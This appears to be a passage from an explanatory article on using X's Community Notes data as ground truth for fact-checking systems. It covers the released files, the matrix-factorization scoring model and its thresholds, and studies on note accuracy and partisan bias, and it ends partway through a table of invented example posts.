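# Community Notes as Ground Truth for Fact-Checking Social Media Posts

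## How Community Notes works and what data it releases

Community Notes is a system on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate those notes. When enough raters who usually disagree with one another find a note helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. X also publishes the notes, the ratings and a record of each note's status in files that anyone can download. Researchers use these files to train and test automated fact-checkers, which are programs that judge whether a claim is true or write a correction to it. However, raters judge whether a note is helpful, and how well their ratings indicate truth is disputed.

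A post on X claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy, the wife of US president John F. Kennedy, had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes*, a contributor proposed a note refuting the claim the same day, and about three hours later the note had enough support for X to show it under the post. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. After about a day, the note lost its "helpful" status and X stopped showing it.

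While it lasted, that post and its note gave fact-checking researchers what they want, a claim in its original wording with a correction beside it. The Community Notes files of 1 October 2026 hold 3,133,544 notes, of which X shows about 267,500 to the public. Even those public notes are more than twice as numerous as the professional fact-checks that Wack and Warren (2026) worked with in *Fact-check?*, which were 117,993 English-language reports published by 39 organisations between 1995 and 2025. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) found notes in 103 languages, with English prominent among them, on 1,016,673 different posts from the programme's first four years.

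Posts with notes are ones that people published, with whatever jokes, screenshots and half-truths they contained, whereas many test sets for automated fact-checking create false claims by altering true ones, as Wack and Warren point out. New notes also arrive every day, so a language model can be tested on posts published after its training ended. This is a cleaner test than asking about a famous old falsehood, which the model may have seen debunked in its training data.

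### The life of a note

Anyone can sign up as a contributor if they have been active on X for six months, have a verified phone number and have a clean record under the platform's rules. New contributors can only rate notes. Under a system introduced in Twitter's 2022 announcement, *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes*, they start with a Rating Impact score of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. The score rises when a contributor's rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it does not. Contributors who repeatedly write notes that raters reject can temporarily lose the right to write. The system screens out careless people, but it also rewards contributors for predicting the outcome, which may shift some ratings towards the expected result and away from the rater's own opinion.

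A contributor with writing rights can attach a note to any post. Ordinary users can request one. When a post collects enough requests, X alerts its most successful note writers. Since September 2025, AI programs have also submitted notes through a public interface.

A contributor writing a note first marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and selects reasons. The reasons for a misleading post include a factual error, manipulated media, outdated information, missing context, an unverified claim presented as fact, and satire that readers might take seriously. The contributor then adds a short explanation, usually with a link, and indicates whether most people would trust the source. Contributors often use the "not misleading" option to argue with other contributors, and many of these notes begin with "NNN", for "note not needed". X never shows "not misleading" notes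 under the post, regardless of their ratings.

Other contributors then rate the note as "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful" and can tick reasons for their rating. Inaccuracy is only one of the reasons for marking a note down. A rater can also do so because the note's sources are irrelevant, it expresses opinion, or the post did not need a note.

Every note has the status Needs More Ratings (NMR in the data) until X's scoring program changes it to Helpful ("Currently Rated Helpful", or CRH) or Not Helpful ("Currently Rated Not Helpful", or CRNH). The program bases this decision on agreement between raters whose past ratings diverge, not on a vote count. A note rated Helpful or Not Helpful is a decided note. Further ratings can reverse a decision, as they did with the Kennedy note, but the status locks after two weeks, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community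 Notes* (2026).

The general public sees only notes with Helpful status, which appear in a box headed "Readers added context". Contributors can also see the rest. X says on its help page that its staff cannot edit notes, that a note does not lead X to remove or label the post, and that the post's author can ask for an additional review. A post can attract many notes without the public seeing any of them. On 25 August 2023 Donald Trump posted his police mugshot with a caption about election interference, and contributors wrote 90 notes on it, more than on any other post in the four years that Mohammadi and colleagues studied. None of the 90 had Helpful status when they wrote their paper.

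### History

Twitter began the programme in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch. The pilot displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, which left the outcome open to partisan voting, and Twitter later replaced the count with the present search for agreement across viewpoints. The official roll-out came on 6 October 2022, and *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) starts its data from that date. Birdwatch became Community Notes in November 2022, after Elon Musk had bought the company, and users outside the United States could soon view notes as well, as Search Engine Journal reported. Contributors wrote about 19,000 notes in 2022, 365,000 in 2023 and more than a million in 2024, by Wack and Warren's counts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter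 and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, lists Meta, TikTok and YouTube among the companies that have since adopted similar systems. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking in the United States when it adopted its system, which also requires agreement between people who have disagreed before. These companies release far less data than X, so research on notes as labels is almost entirely research on X. Meta has a site where people can browse published notes, but its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, says only that the company is still working out how best to share them more widely.

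### The released files

X publishes new data files daily and also makes the source code of the scoring program public. Each release, or snapshot, is cumulative and contains everything since January 2021 that contributors have not deleted, up to a cut-off about 48 hours before publication. The files are plain-text tables, and five of them matter for fact-checking research.

| File | What it records | Main fields |
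|---|---|---|
| Notes | Each note as its writer submitted it | `noteId`, `tweetId` (the post), `createdAtMillis` (time of writing), the misleading or not misleading choice, the reasons, `trustworthySources`, `summary` (the note's text) |
| Ratings | Each rating of a note | `noteId`, `raterParticipantId`, `createdAtMillis`, `helpfulnessLevel`, the reasons |
| Note status history | What the scoring program decided, and when | `noteId`, the first decided status, the latest decided status and the current status, each with its time |
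| User enrolment | Each contributor's standing in the programme | `enrollmentState` |
| Note requests | Users' requests for a note on a post | The post's ID and the time of the request |

Researchers can join the first three tables on `noteId`. The October 2026 snapshot contains 235,338,530 ratings, about 75 per note on average, though they are heavily concentrated on a minority of notes. The enrolment file shows which contributors are AI programs, and the dashboard *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* uses it to separate their notes from those written by people.

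The *API Access* page of Birdwatch Archive, an independent website that republishes the data, includes a note from late November 2022 about COVID-19 vaccines. Its `summary` reads, in part, that the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, "is more than seven times higher from COVID-19 than the vaccine". The writer ticked the boxes for a factual error and for missing context and left the others blank. The notes file identifies a post only by its number, so anyone who wants the claim itself has to fetch the post from X, and some posts will no longer be available. Wack and Warren collected posts that users had questioned in January and February 2026, and by August 11.5% of them were deleted, private or otherwise unavailable.

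The status history records only a note's first decision, latest decision and current status, with their times, and omits any changes in between. For the Kennedy note, the first and latest decisions would both be Helpful, and the current status would be Needs More Ratings. Anyone who looked only at the current status would wrongly conclude that raters had never agreed on the note.

Several smaller traps await people who work with the files:

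- X changed the rating form in mid-2021 from two answers to three and moved the answer to a new column, so a program that reads only `helpfulnessLevel` misses the first months. Birdwatch's *Download Data*, the early guide to the files, lists this and other changes.
- A note without any decision has −1 where the time of its first decision would stand. Software that takes this for a date turns it into the last second of 1969, as on Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note*.
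- Note and post numbers run to 19 digits, more than ordinary floating-point numbers hold exactly. The sample records on Birdwatch Archive's API page all have IDs ending in two zeros, a sign of rounding, and a rounded ID no longer matches the right post.

When a writer deletes a note, its text disappears from later snapshots, according to the Birdwatch guide, but its entry in the status history stays, leaving a label without the text it applies to. X also keeps only the newest snapshot online. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of how raters divide, uses the ratings file of 14 June 2026, which X no longer offers for download. Teams that download the data a few months apart will therefore have different versions, and a team that does not keep its own copy cannot repeat its work exactly.

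Community Notes is more open than is usual for a social network. Contributors appear under pseudonyms, such as the string of 64 letters and digits that identifies one rater in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating*. The string stays the same across ratings, so a researcher can follow how one person rates over time without knowing who it is. The scoring program needs this rating history, and outsiders can run the program on the public files. They can also read the code to find rules that affect the labels. Wack and Warren did so in August 2026 and found the filter that keeps "not misleading" notes from public display.

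### Ground truth, and three uses of notes

Ground truth is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or test an automated system, though some may be wrong. A tester gives a system 1,000 claims, compares its answers with the labels and reports the share that match. If 100 of the labels are wrong, a system that answers every claim correctly scores 90%, and one that has learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes scores higher. The score alone does not show whether a mismatch comes from an error in the system or in the label.

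Notes supply three different things under this name, and each asks something different of the note.

The most ambitious is a veracity label, which marks a claim as true or false. *CommunityFact* (2026), a test set of 15,992 claims in five languages, starts from notes with Helpful status and splits each post and note into single claims. A claim from the post that the note refutes is labeled FALSE, and a claim that the note supports or clarifies is labeled TRUE. The pipeline can run again on any later snapshot, which keeps the test set up to date. However, raters on X judged the notes, not the individual claims, and *CommunityFact* infers the truth of each claim from the note's wording. The Kennedy claim would have been labeled FALSE in a set built from a snapshot taken on the one day its note had Helpful status, and would have been missing from a set built from a later snapshot.

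Other researchers study whether an explanation is helpful, and they use the note's status directly as the label. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) covers 104,966 posts, 58,569 of them in English, with notes from January 2021 to December 2024. It reruns X's scoring program on the public ratings, drops every note that still needed more ratings, and has systems predict which of the remaining notes raters found helpful, and for which of 18 reasons. This use makes no claim about whether the post is true. If raters reject an accurate note because it is badly written or because they think the post needs no note, "not helpful" is still the correct label, since it records what the raters decided.

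The third use treats the note's text, rather than its label, as a reference answer for programs that write corrections. *GitSearch* (2026) presents a program that searches the web for missing evidence and drafts a note. The paper compares the drafts with human-written notes of Helpful status on shared wording, similarity of meaning, and the share of the human note's links that the draft also cites. The last measure penalizes a sound draft that reaches the same conclusion from a different source. The paper's main measure is the verdicts of human judges, who did not need a reference note.

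## How ratings are turned into a note's status

X fits a statistical model to all contributors' ratings at once, uses it to score each note, and decides the note's status by comparing that score with a threshold. Anyone who uses notes as labels therefore also relies on the model to determine which positive ratings count.

In the early Birdwatch pilot, Twitter used a vote count that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter replaced this with matrix factorization, a technique that recommender systems use to predict which films or products each person will like. Twitter instead used it to subtract each user's tastes from the ratings and give every note one score.

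### What the model predicts

Picture a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell holds 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". Nearly all cells are empty, since nobody rates more than a tiny fraction of the notes. The scoring program looks for the values that best reproduce the filled cells under this formula:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

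The left side is the predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u*. Each term on the right accounts for a different reason why someone might press "Helpful":

- The global mean, μ, covers the general tendency of raters to approve of notes.
- The rater intercept, i_u, covers one rater's leniency. Someone who marks almost everything "Helpful" has a high one, and their approval says little about any particular note.
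- The product of the rater factor and the note factor, f_u f_n, covers shared viewpoint. Both factors are positive or negative numbers on the same scale. If they have the same sign, the product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If the signs differ, it falls.
- The note intercept, i_n, covers what remains, which is approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. This is the note's score, and X requires at least 0.40 for Helpful status.

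The program has no labels marking raters as left or right. It infers the factors from who agrees with whom across many notes, and which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary. Because each person has only one factor, the program can represent only one line of division, and the line along which raters disagree most gives the best fit. To identify that line, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, matched 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with separate data on people's ideological positions in 13 countries. They found that the factor captures the main polarizing dimension.

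Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor in 2022 but kept only one, because the second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) still describes a single factor, which guards against overfitting, or fitting quirks of the data that do not recur. Disagreements along other lines, such as between doctors and lay people, end up in the note intercept or the unexplained error.

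### The penalties

With so few ratings per note, many sets of values would fit the table almost equally well. The program chooses among them by minimizing this sum:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part is the squared difference between actual and predicted ratings. The rest is a penalty that grows as the intercepts and factors move away from zero, so the program gives a note a high intercept only if that reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty.

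The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so when viewpoint and quality could both explain a set of ratings, the program uses viewpoint first. Wojcik and colleagues chose this ratio because they thought displaying a bad note would do more harm to the community and to Twitter's reputation than missing a good one.

How much the penalty matters for one note depends on the number of ratings the note has. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works this out. Take a note with *k* ratings and subtract from each rating whatever the global mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term predict. What is left of each rating is its residual. If the average residual is r̄, the intercept that minimizes the sum is

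$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

This is the average the note would have if nearly nine more people had rated it, each with a residual of zero. Laprevotte calls these extra ratings "ghost ratings".

The number 8.97, which is not in the formula for the penalties, is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note in the data (about 60). The multiplication is needed because X's program scales errors and penalties differently from the printed sum. *Two Fault Lines* interprets the open-source code differently and adds up the squared errors without rescaling. On that reading, the note would have only 0.15 of a ghost rating, and the penalty would hardly matter after the first few ratings. Laprevotte's reading fits X's decisions better, since he finds many undecided notes with an average residual above 0.40 that need only more ratings to be decided.

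### Equal approval from one side and from both

Three invented notes show what the penalties do. Each has 40 ratings, 32 "Helpful" and 8 "Not Helpful". For simplicity, assume that the global mean and leniency add up to a baseline of 0.3 for every rater, and that every rater has a factor of +1 or −1. A "Helpful" rating is then 0.7 above the baseline and a "Not Helpful" rating is 0.3 below it. The penalties use the strengths Laprevotte derives, 8.97 on the note's intercept and a fifth of that on its factor.

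| Who rated the note | Note intercept | Note factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people from each side, 16 of them approving on each | 0.41 | 0 | Reaches 0.40 |
| 40 people from one side, 32 of them approving | 0.08 | 0.40 | Undecided |
| 32 people from one side, all approving, and 8 from the other, all rejecting | 0.16 | 0.50 | Undecided |

For the note with mixed raters, viewpoint explains nothing, because both sides approved equally. The whole surplus goes to the intercept.

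When all 40 raters come from one side, there is no way to tell from the ratings whether they liked the note for its quality or its slant. The program splits the credit according to the penalty on each term, giving five parts to the factor (slant) and one to the intercept (quality). An excellent note can therefore score low just because nobody from the other side has rated it yet.

The note that split its raters gets a higher intercept than the one-sided note, even though eight people rejected it. The rejections let the program estimate the other side's view, and the midpoint between the two sides' views is slightly above zero. The intercept is still far below 0.40, and no number of further ratings split the same way would raise it that far.

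None of the three notes gets Not Helpful status, which in the 2022 version required an intercept of −0.08 or less. A partisan note usually stays at Needs More Ratings, so a researcher who treats undecided notes as bad would mix partisan notes with notes that simply went unread. The calculation simplifies X's procedure by holding the raters' values fixed, whereas X's program estimates notes and raters together and repeats the whole fit every hour.

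### From the score to a status

To earn Helpful status, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40. According to Laprevotte, its factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly slanted notes whatever their intercept. The rules in the 2022 paper had no such limit. The note also needs at least five ratings and a minimum surplus of "Helpful" over "Not Helpful" ratings, and it must pass several filters based on the reasons that raters tick. X then holds the note briefly before showing it.

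Wojcik and colleagues fitted the model twice. They first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, then ran the factorization and gave each remaining note a provisional status. Next, they compared each rater's ratings with those statuses, using only early ratings that the rater could not have copied from a published result. They removed raters who matched less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written notes that raters mostly disliked. The filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, and a second fit on the remaining data set the final statuses. The program's guide still describes the ten-rating requirement and a minimum score, and Community Notes justifies the minimum score as a defence against misuse.

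The filter removes careless and hostile raters, but it also removes people who were right when the provisional majority was wrong, and it cannot distinguish between them. The remaining raters were selected for agreeing with the outcome, so near-unanimous ratings on a displayed note are weaker evidence than they seem.

Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) documents a second route to Not Helpful status, which X added in February 2025. The rule calculates approval separately for raters with positive and negative factors. A note becomes Not Helpful if at least three people on each side have rated it, approval is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the average of the two is 0.3 or less. For example, a note with 40% approval on one side can qualify only if approval on the other is 20% or less. X introduced the rule to improve the quality of the proposed notes that contributors see. It also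 changed the labels, because some notes that would have stayed undecided in 2024 became Not Helpful in 2025 with the same ratings.

### Why the number of ratings matters

The ghost ratings make 0.40 a test of quantity as well as approval. To reach it, a note with average residual r̄ needs at least 8.97 × 0.40 / (r̄ − 0.40) ratings:

| Average residual | Ratings needed for an intercept of 0.40 |
|---|---|
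| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

Suppose two notes both have an average residual of 0.50. One is on a post that millions of people saw and has 40 ratings, so its intercept is 0.41. The other is on a post that few people saw and has 20 ratings, so its intercept is 0.35. Raters liked the notes equally, but X can display only the first. The second may never get enough ratings to be displayed, as happens to many notes.

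A decided note has passed two tests, one for approval and one for the number of ratings, but the files don't report the results separately. An undecided note may be contested, one-sided, or on a topic that drew little interest. People collecting labels have to check who rated it in the ratings file to tell which.

Laprevotte also points out that a "Helpful" rating can make a note lose its status. Each new rating raises the total residual that a note needs by 0.40, so a rating with a residual below 0.40 counts against the note. For example, a note with 20 ratings and an average residual of 0.58 has an intercept just over 0.40. If a very lenient rater, for whom the model predicted 0.75, then marks it "Helpful", the residual is only 0.25. The intercept falls to 0.395, and the note no longer qualifies.

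Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, trace the slowness to another feature of the model. After adjusting for ideology, it gives every remaining rater the same influence on the estimate of a note's quality. Someone who has judged hundreds of notes well counts no more than someone who barely passed the filter, so the program needs more ratings to reach a firm estimate. Goyal and colleagues propose adding a measure of each rater's quality. This would let the program decide the status of notes with few but reliable ratings, but it would also give some contributors more power over what the public sees.

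### What X has added since

The single factorization of 2022 is now one part of a larger program. As Community Notes described it in 2025, the program runs several versions of the factorization side by side on different portions of the ratings, then reconciles their results. The Core model handles notes whose ratings come mostly from countries where Community Notes is well established, such as the United States. The Expansion model covers countries where it started recently. Topic models use only notes on a given subject, which a classifier identifies from the words of the posts. They skip the filter on raters because it would leave them too little data.

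Raters can also tick "Incorrect" as a reason for disliking a note. The program estimates how likely each rater is to tick it, given the rater's and the note's factors, and looks for notes that get an unexpected number of ticks from people who would not normally use it. Community Notes holds these notes to a higher threshold for Helpful status, and can block them from that status if the signal is strong. This tests truth more directly than a general rating of helpfulness, but it depends on raters noticing the error and can only count against a note.

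X put the Gaussian scorer into production on 10 November 2025, according to Laprevotte. This separate model can give Helpful status to notes with fewer ratings after the Core model has evaluated them. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, links the change to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. A collection of notes from both before and after November 2025 therefore contains Helpful labels assigned under two sets of rules. A note that X displayed in 2026 with a dozen ratings might have stayed undecided a year earlier.

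Ordinary ratings come from contributors who saw the post in their own feed, and many of them already have a view on the subject. To get less self-selected ratings, X has also begun to occasionally show randomly chosen notes to users it picks at random. The released files label these ratings `population_sampled`. Laprevotte pooled them for notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 and found that, on notes X had published, 90.8% of the "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" ratings were "Helpful". This share is high, but it is not a fully independent check, because X's program also uses these ratings to decide what to publish.

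X says in the public repository that it develops the scoring code internally and exports it there each time it deploys an update, so outsiders can follow these changes. Reproducing their combined effect is harder. *Two Fault Lines* refitted a version of the model with two factors on 212.9 million ratings and compared the note intercepts with X's decisions. A randomly chosen Helpful note has a higher intercept than a randomly chosen Not Helpful note 99.3% of the time. When the second note is drawn from all other statuses combined, the figure is 88.0%.

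The simple formula errs mostly at the border between Helpful and undecided. Laprevotte rebuilt the Core model with its main conditions but without the filters based on the reasons raters tick. The rebuilt version passed 77.8% of the notes that Core had made Helpful, but about a third of the notes it passed were not Helpful under Core. So the simple formula explains well why X accepts one note and rejects another, but it only roughly predicts which notes with middling scores X displays. For those, researchers should use the recorded status or run X's full program.

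### How Twitter tested the method

Wojcik and colleagues started with 15,368 notes from the first 45 weeks of the pilot. After they dropped notes and raters with too few ratings, 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters remained. They wanted notes that changed what readers believed about a misleading post and that people of different politics found helpful. Nearly all of the evidence for their method came from Twitter itself.

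They measured both by surveying Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. The team used a survey of 7,387 people in December 2021 to choose between candidate algorithms, and another of 15,935 people in April 2022 to evaluate the chosen one. They randomly assigned respondents to three groups. The first saw a post alone and the second saw the post with its note, and both said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. The third also saw the post with its note, but said how helpful the note was.

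In December, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The 41% is probably too high, because the team used the same survey to pick the best of several algorithms and because it is based on far fewer respondents. In April the reduction was 26%. The share of people who strongly disagreed with the claim rose from 29% without a note to 44% with one. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

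Opinions of the notes themselves divided by party. In April, 64% of respondents found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful, including 78% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. The gap was still narrower than under the old rule in the December survey, where 47% of Republicans found the new method's notes helpful, compared with 35% for the old rule's notes, while the share of Democrats rose only from 71% to 75%. The Republican figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the gain could be much smaller or larger.

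The team then ran a live experiment on Twitter from 27 July to 27 September 2022. They let 20% of US users see Helpful notes under posts and compared them with users who saw none. Over three two-week periods, likes on posts with notes were 28% to 34% lower, and retweets were 28% to 30% lower. These effects are large, and they were measured from users' behaviour rather than survey answers.

Neither the surveys nor the experiment tested whether the notes were true. Wojcik and colleagues called a note "objectively informative" if it made readers less likely to agree with the post's claim, which a persuasive but false note could also do. The notes had no significant effect on how accurate respondents rated the post, even though they changed what people believed about the claim. The team suspected that some readers still called a post accurate because they thought it conveyed a larger truth.

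They also checked the notes by hand before showing them to respondents. For the April survey they started with 103 notes that the algorithm had scored at 0.3 or more, roughly the top 6% at the time, though some fell short of the 0.40 needed for display. They removed 57. Most were on deleted posts, made no sense out of context, or concerned posts that might be harmful or break Twitter's rules. Three contained factual errors on matters of broad public interest.

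## Whether a helpful note means the post is false

Someone who builds a set of true and false claims from Community Notes assumes that a note is accurate if raters who usually disagree found it helpful, and that a post is false if an accurate note disputes it. X's scoring program uses only ratings, so it can support only the claim that these raters found the note helpful. Researchers have to check by other means whether helpful notes are accurate and whether posts with accurate notes are false.

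### Three labels that datasets merge

A displayed note comes with three labels: its author's classification of the post, the reasons the author selected, and the note's status. The classification and reasons are one contributor's opinion of the post, and the status is the raters' collective opinion of the note, so none of the three is a verdict on a particular claim.

Contributors do not always classify the same post the same way. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) studied 25,912 English-language notes from the pilot, on 18,805 posts. About 22% of the posts had more than one note, and on those an average of 83.1% of the notes matched the majority classification. A dataset that takes the classification from a single note will therefore sometimes record the minority view.

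Contributors do not always tick "factual error" for false claims, although it seems the closest of the listed reasons to "false". *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several posts with their notes and the boxes that contributors ticked. One post used a map to argue that California is really a Republican state and that election fraud hides it. A contributor replied that the map shows Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984, and ticked "outdated information" but not "factual error". A researcher who kept only notes with "factual error" ticked would miss this false claim.

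Another post claimed that someone had set off $100,000 worth of fireworks at the streamer Kai Cenat's setup. According to the note, one of the photos shows a 2019 house fire in Atlanta. That discredits the photo, but someone may still have set off the fireworks. A third post praised Community Notes as the only good thing Elon Musk had added to Twitter. The note's contributor ticked "factual error" and pointed out that Twitter launched the system in 2021, before Musk bought the company. The correction is right, but the post is mostly opinion, and only its assumption that Musk added the system is false.

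Researchers can still use the boxes that note writers tick to sort notes roughly by type and decide which to read first. Borenstein and colleagues found that writers who link to a professional fact-check tick "factual error" and "unverified claim presented as fact" more often than other writers, and "outdated information" and "satire" less often.

Some notes don't dispute any claim. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) found contributors using notes to flag undisclosed gambling advertisements that stayed online although X's rules prohibit them. Such a note can be accurate, useful and popular with raters of every political view even though the post contains no false claim. Borenstein and colleagues removed 44,000 notes containing the words "ad", "spam" or "phishing" before analysing the rest as corrections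 of misinformation.

### Whether helpful notes are accurate

The best-known check on accuracy concerns notes on COVID-19 vaccines. A team led by the University of California San Diego published it in 2024 as a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. The team analysed 657 notes, mainly about adverse events and conspiracy theories, according to Scimex's *Community notes can help counter COVID-19 vax misinformation on X (formerly Twitter)*. It checked the accuracy of a random sample of 205 notes from the year after the system's worldwide launch in December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

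ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 97% of the 205 notes sampled were judged entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5%, or one note, inaccurate. Some later papers give 98% for the same study, a difference of about two notes. Sampling error matters more, since a result of 97% in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate from about 94% to 99%.

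The vaccine notes were nearly always accurate, but vaccines are a favourable case because contributors can cite a large medical literature and reviewers can check notes against it. No such literature exists for a shooting that happened an hour ago. The reviewers also judged what the notes stated, so 97% is not the share of posts that were false. People wrote all of these notes, before AI note writers were introduced.

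Comparisons with professional fact-checkers, such as Saeed, Traub and colleagues' *Crowdsourced Fact-checking at Twitter* (2022), also use notes from the pilot. Pilarski and colleagues conclude from that study that contributors do important work in refuting false claims that continue to circulate after journalists have checked them. Notes on such claims are among the safest sources of a "false" label, because the professional verdict does not depend on the raters.

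Pilarski and colleagues also compared notes with articles from fact-checking websites. They collected 52,505 Twitter replies that linked to an article by Snopes, PolitiFact or Truth or Fiction, and sorted the articles' verdicts into "misleading" and "not misleading". Only 581 posts had both such a reply and a note. On 80.2% of these posts, the majority verdict of the note authors matched that of the linked articles.

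That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Both groups said "misleading" on 464 of the 581 posts, or 79.9%, and at least one said "not misleading" on the other 117. The agreement figure therefore includes only about two posts that both groups called not misleading. Because both call most posts misleading, they would have agreed on about 80% of posts even if each had assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. The comparison confirms that most posts with both kinds of check were misleading, but it cannot show that contributors recognise accurate posts.

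Some of the disagreement may come from the matching. A language model decided whether an article dealt with the same claim as the post, and two research assistants who reviewed pairs it had accepted found 81.4% at least somewhat related. In the other pairs, the article and the note may have been about different things. Pilarski and colleagues also used every note regardless of its status, so their result covers the note writers' classifications but not the raters' judgments.

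Wack and Warren provide a rough test of the raters. They studied posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to verify, and took Grok's answer as the reference. Contributors wrote notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Where such a note existed, X displayed one on 27.5% of the false posts and 15.5% of the true ones. Both stages favour false posts, but the difference is larger when contributors choose which posts to write about than when they rate the notes. Grok makes mistakes, which probably make these differences look smaller. Perplexity, another AI system, confirmed 84.2% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve.

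Ratings against a note are weaker evidence about whether the post is false than ratings in its favor. On the notes that called these posts misleading, 54.3% of the "Not Helpful" ratings included the reason that the post did not need a note, while 29.4% included "Incorrect". Across all such notes written since 2023, the first share was between 52.9% and 57.2% in each year. Raters who reject a note object more often to its presence than to its facts, so treating Not Helpful status as proof that the note is wrong and the post is true will mislabel many posts.

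Some notes are inaccurate. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written note that wrongly disputed the date of a video from a No Kings protest. The ratings kept the note from becoming public, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread until Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it. That post has since disappeared. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told the magazine that her team had seen inaccurate notes before.

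### Partisan contributors

Politics influences which posts contributors choose to write about. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors to the Birdwatch pilot concentrated on posts by people with opposing political views, as Pilarski and colleagues summarize it. This is a reason to distrust a note writer's classification of a post, which may reflect hostility to the person who posted it.

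Defenders of Community Notes reply that the scoring program filters out partisan motives because approval from one side is not enough. A note written to attack an opponent can still earn Helpful status if the opponent's own side finds the correction useful. They argue that the author's motive is harmless once the note has passed, because the accuracy of the label depends on whether the correction is right.

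The reply holds for individual notes but not for the collection as a whole. Scoring starts after a contributor has picked a post, so it cannot add notes that nobody wrote. If both parties posted equally many false claims but one had twice as many active note writers, every displayed note could be accurate and the dataset would still contain about twice as many false claims from the other party. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat that party's favourite topics as a sign of falsehood.

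An uneven count does not prove bias, however, because one side may post more false claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied 1.67 million fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity in *@Grok Is This True?* (2025) and found that both programs were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, which they describe as consistent with earlier work using professional fact-checkers and crowds. Both Republicans and Democrats asked for checks more often on posts by Republicans. Notes alone are not enough to tell whether one party posts more false claims or contributors watch it more closely.

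The filter also removes accurate notes. De la Fuente and colleagues read the 25 suggested notes with the most votes and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had displayed only two. The posts left without a public note included selectively edited footage of Donald Trump and false claims that the 2020 election was stolen. The researchers also sorted about 27,000 Helpful notes by subject, and roughly half dealt with culture, lifestyle and other light news. Helpful notes on conspiracy theories mostly concerned fringe beliefs such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing. Denial of election results and the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration, were less likely to receive one. A set of false claims built from displayed notes will therefore underrepresent falsehoods that one side firmly believes.

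Political opponents can also agree on a note because neither side has the expertise to see that it is wrong. If people of both parties share a misconception about medicine or law, they can all rate a note that repeats it as helpful. The single viewpoint factor in X's model would not detect the error, because raters would not split by viewpoint. The program's check on "Incorrect" ticks helps only if enough people who recognize the error see the note.

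### Whether an accurate note means a false post

An accurate note may not refute the post's claim. The four invented posts below would all plausibly attract a helpful note, and a dataset builder who made the usual inference would label them all "false".

| Post | What the note adds | Reason the author might tick | Is the claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people who died of the disease last month were vaccinated." | Nine in ten people are vaccinated, and vaccination cuts the risk of death by 80% | Missing context | No |
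| "Senator introduces bill to abolish Mondays." | The account publishes satire | Satire | Yes, but its author never meant it as fact |
| "Prices will double by Christmas." | The central bank expects inflation of 3% | Unverified claim presented as fact | Nobody knows until Christmas |
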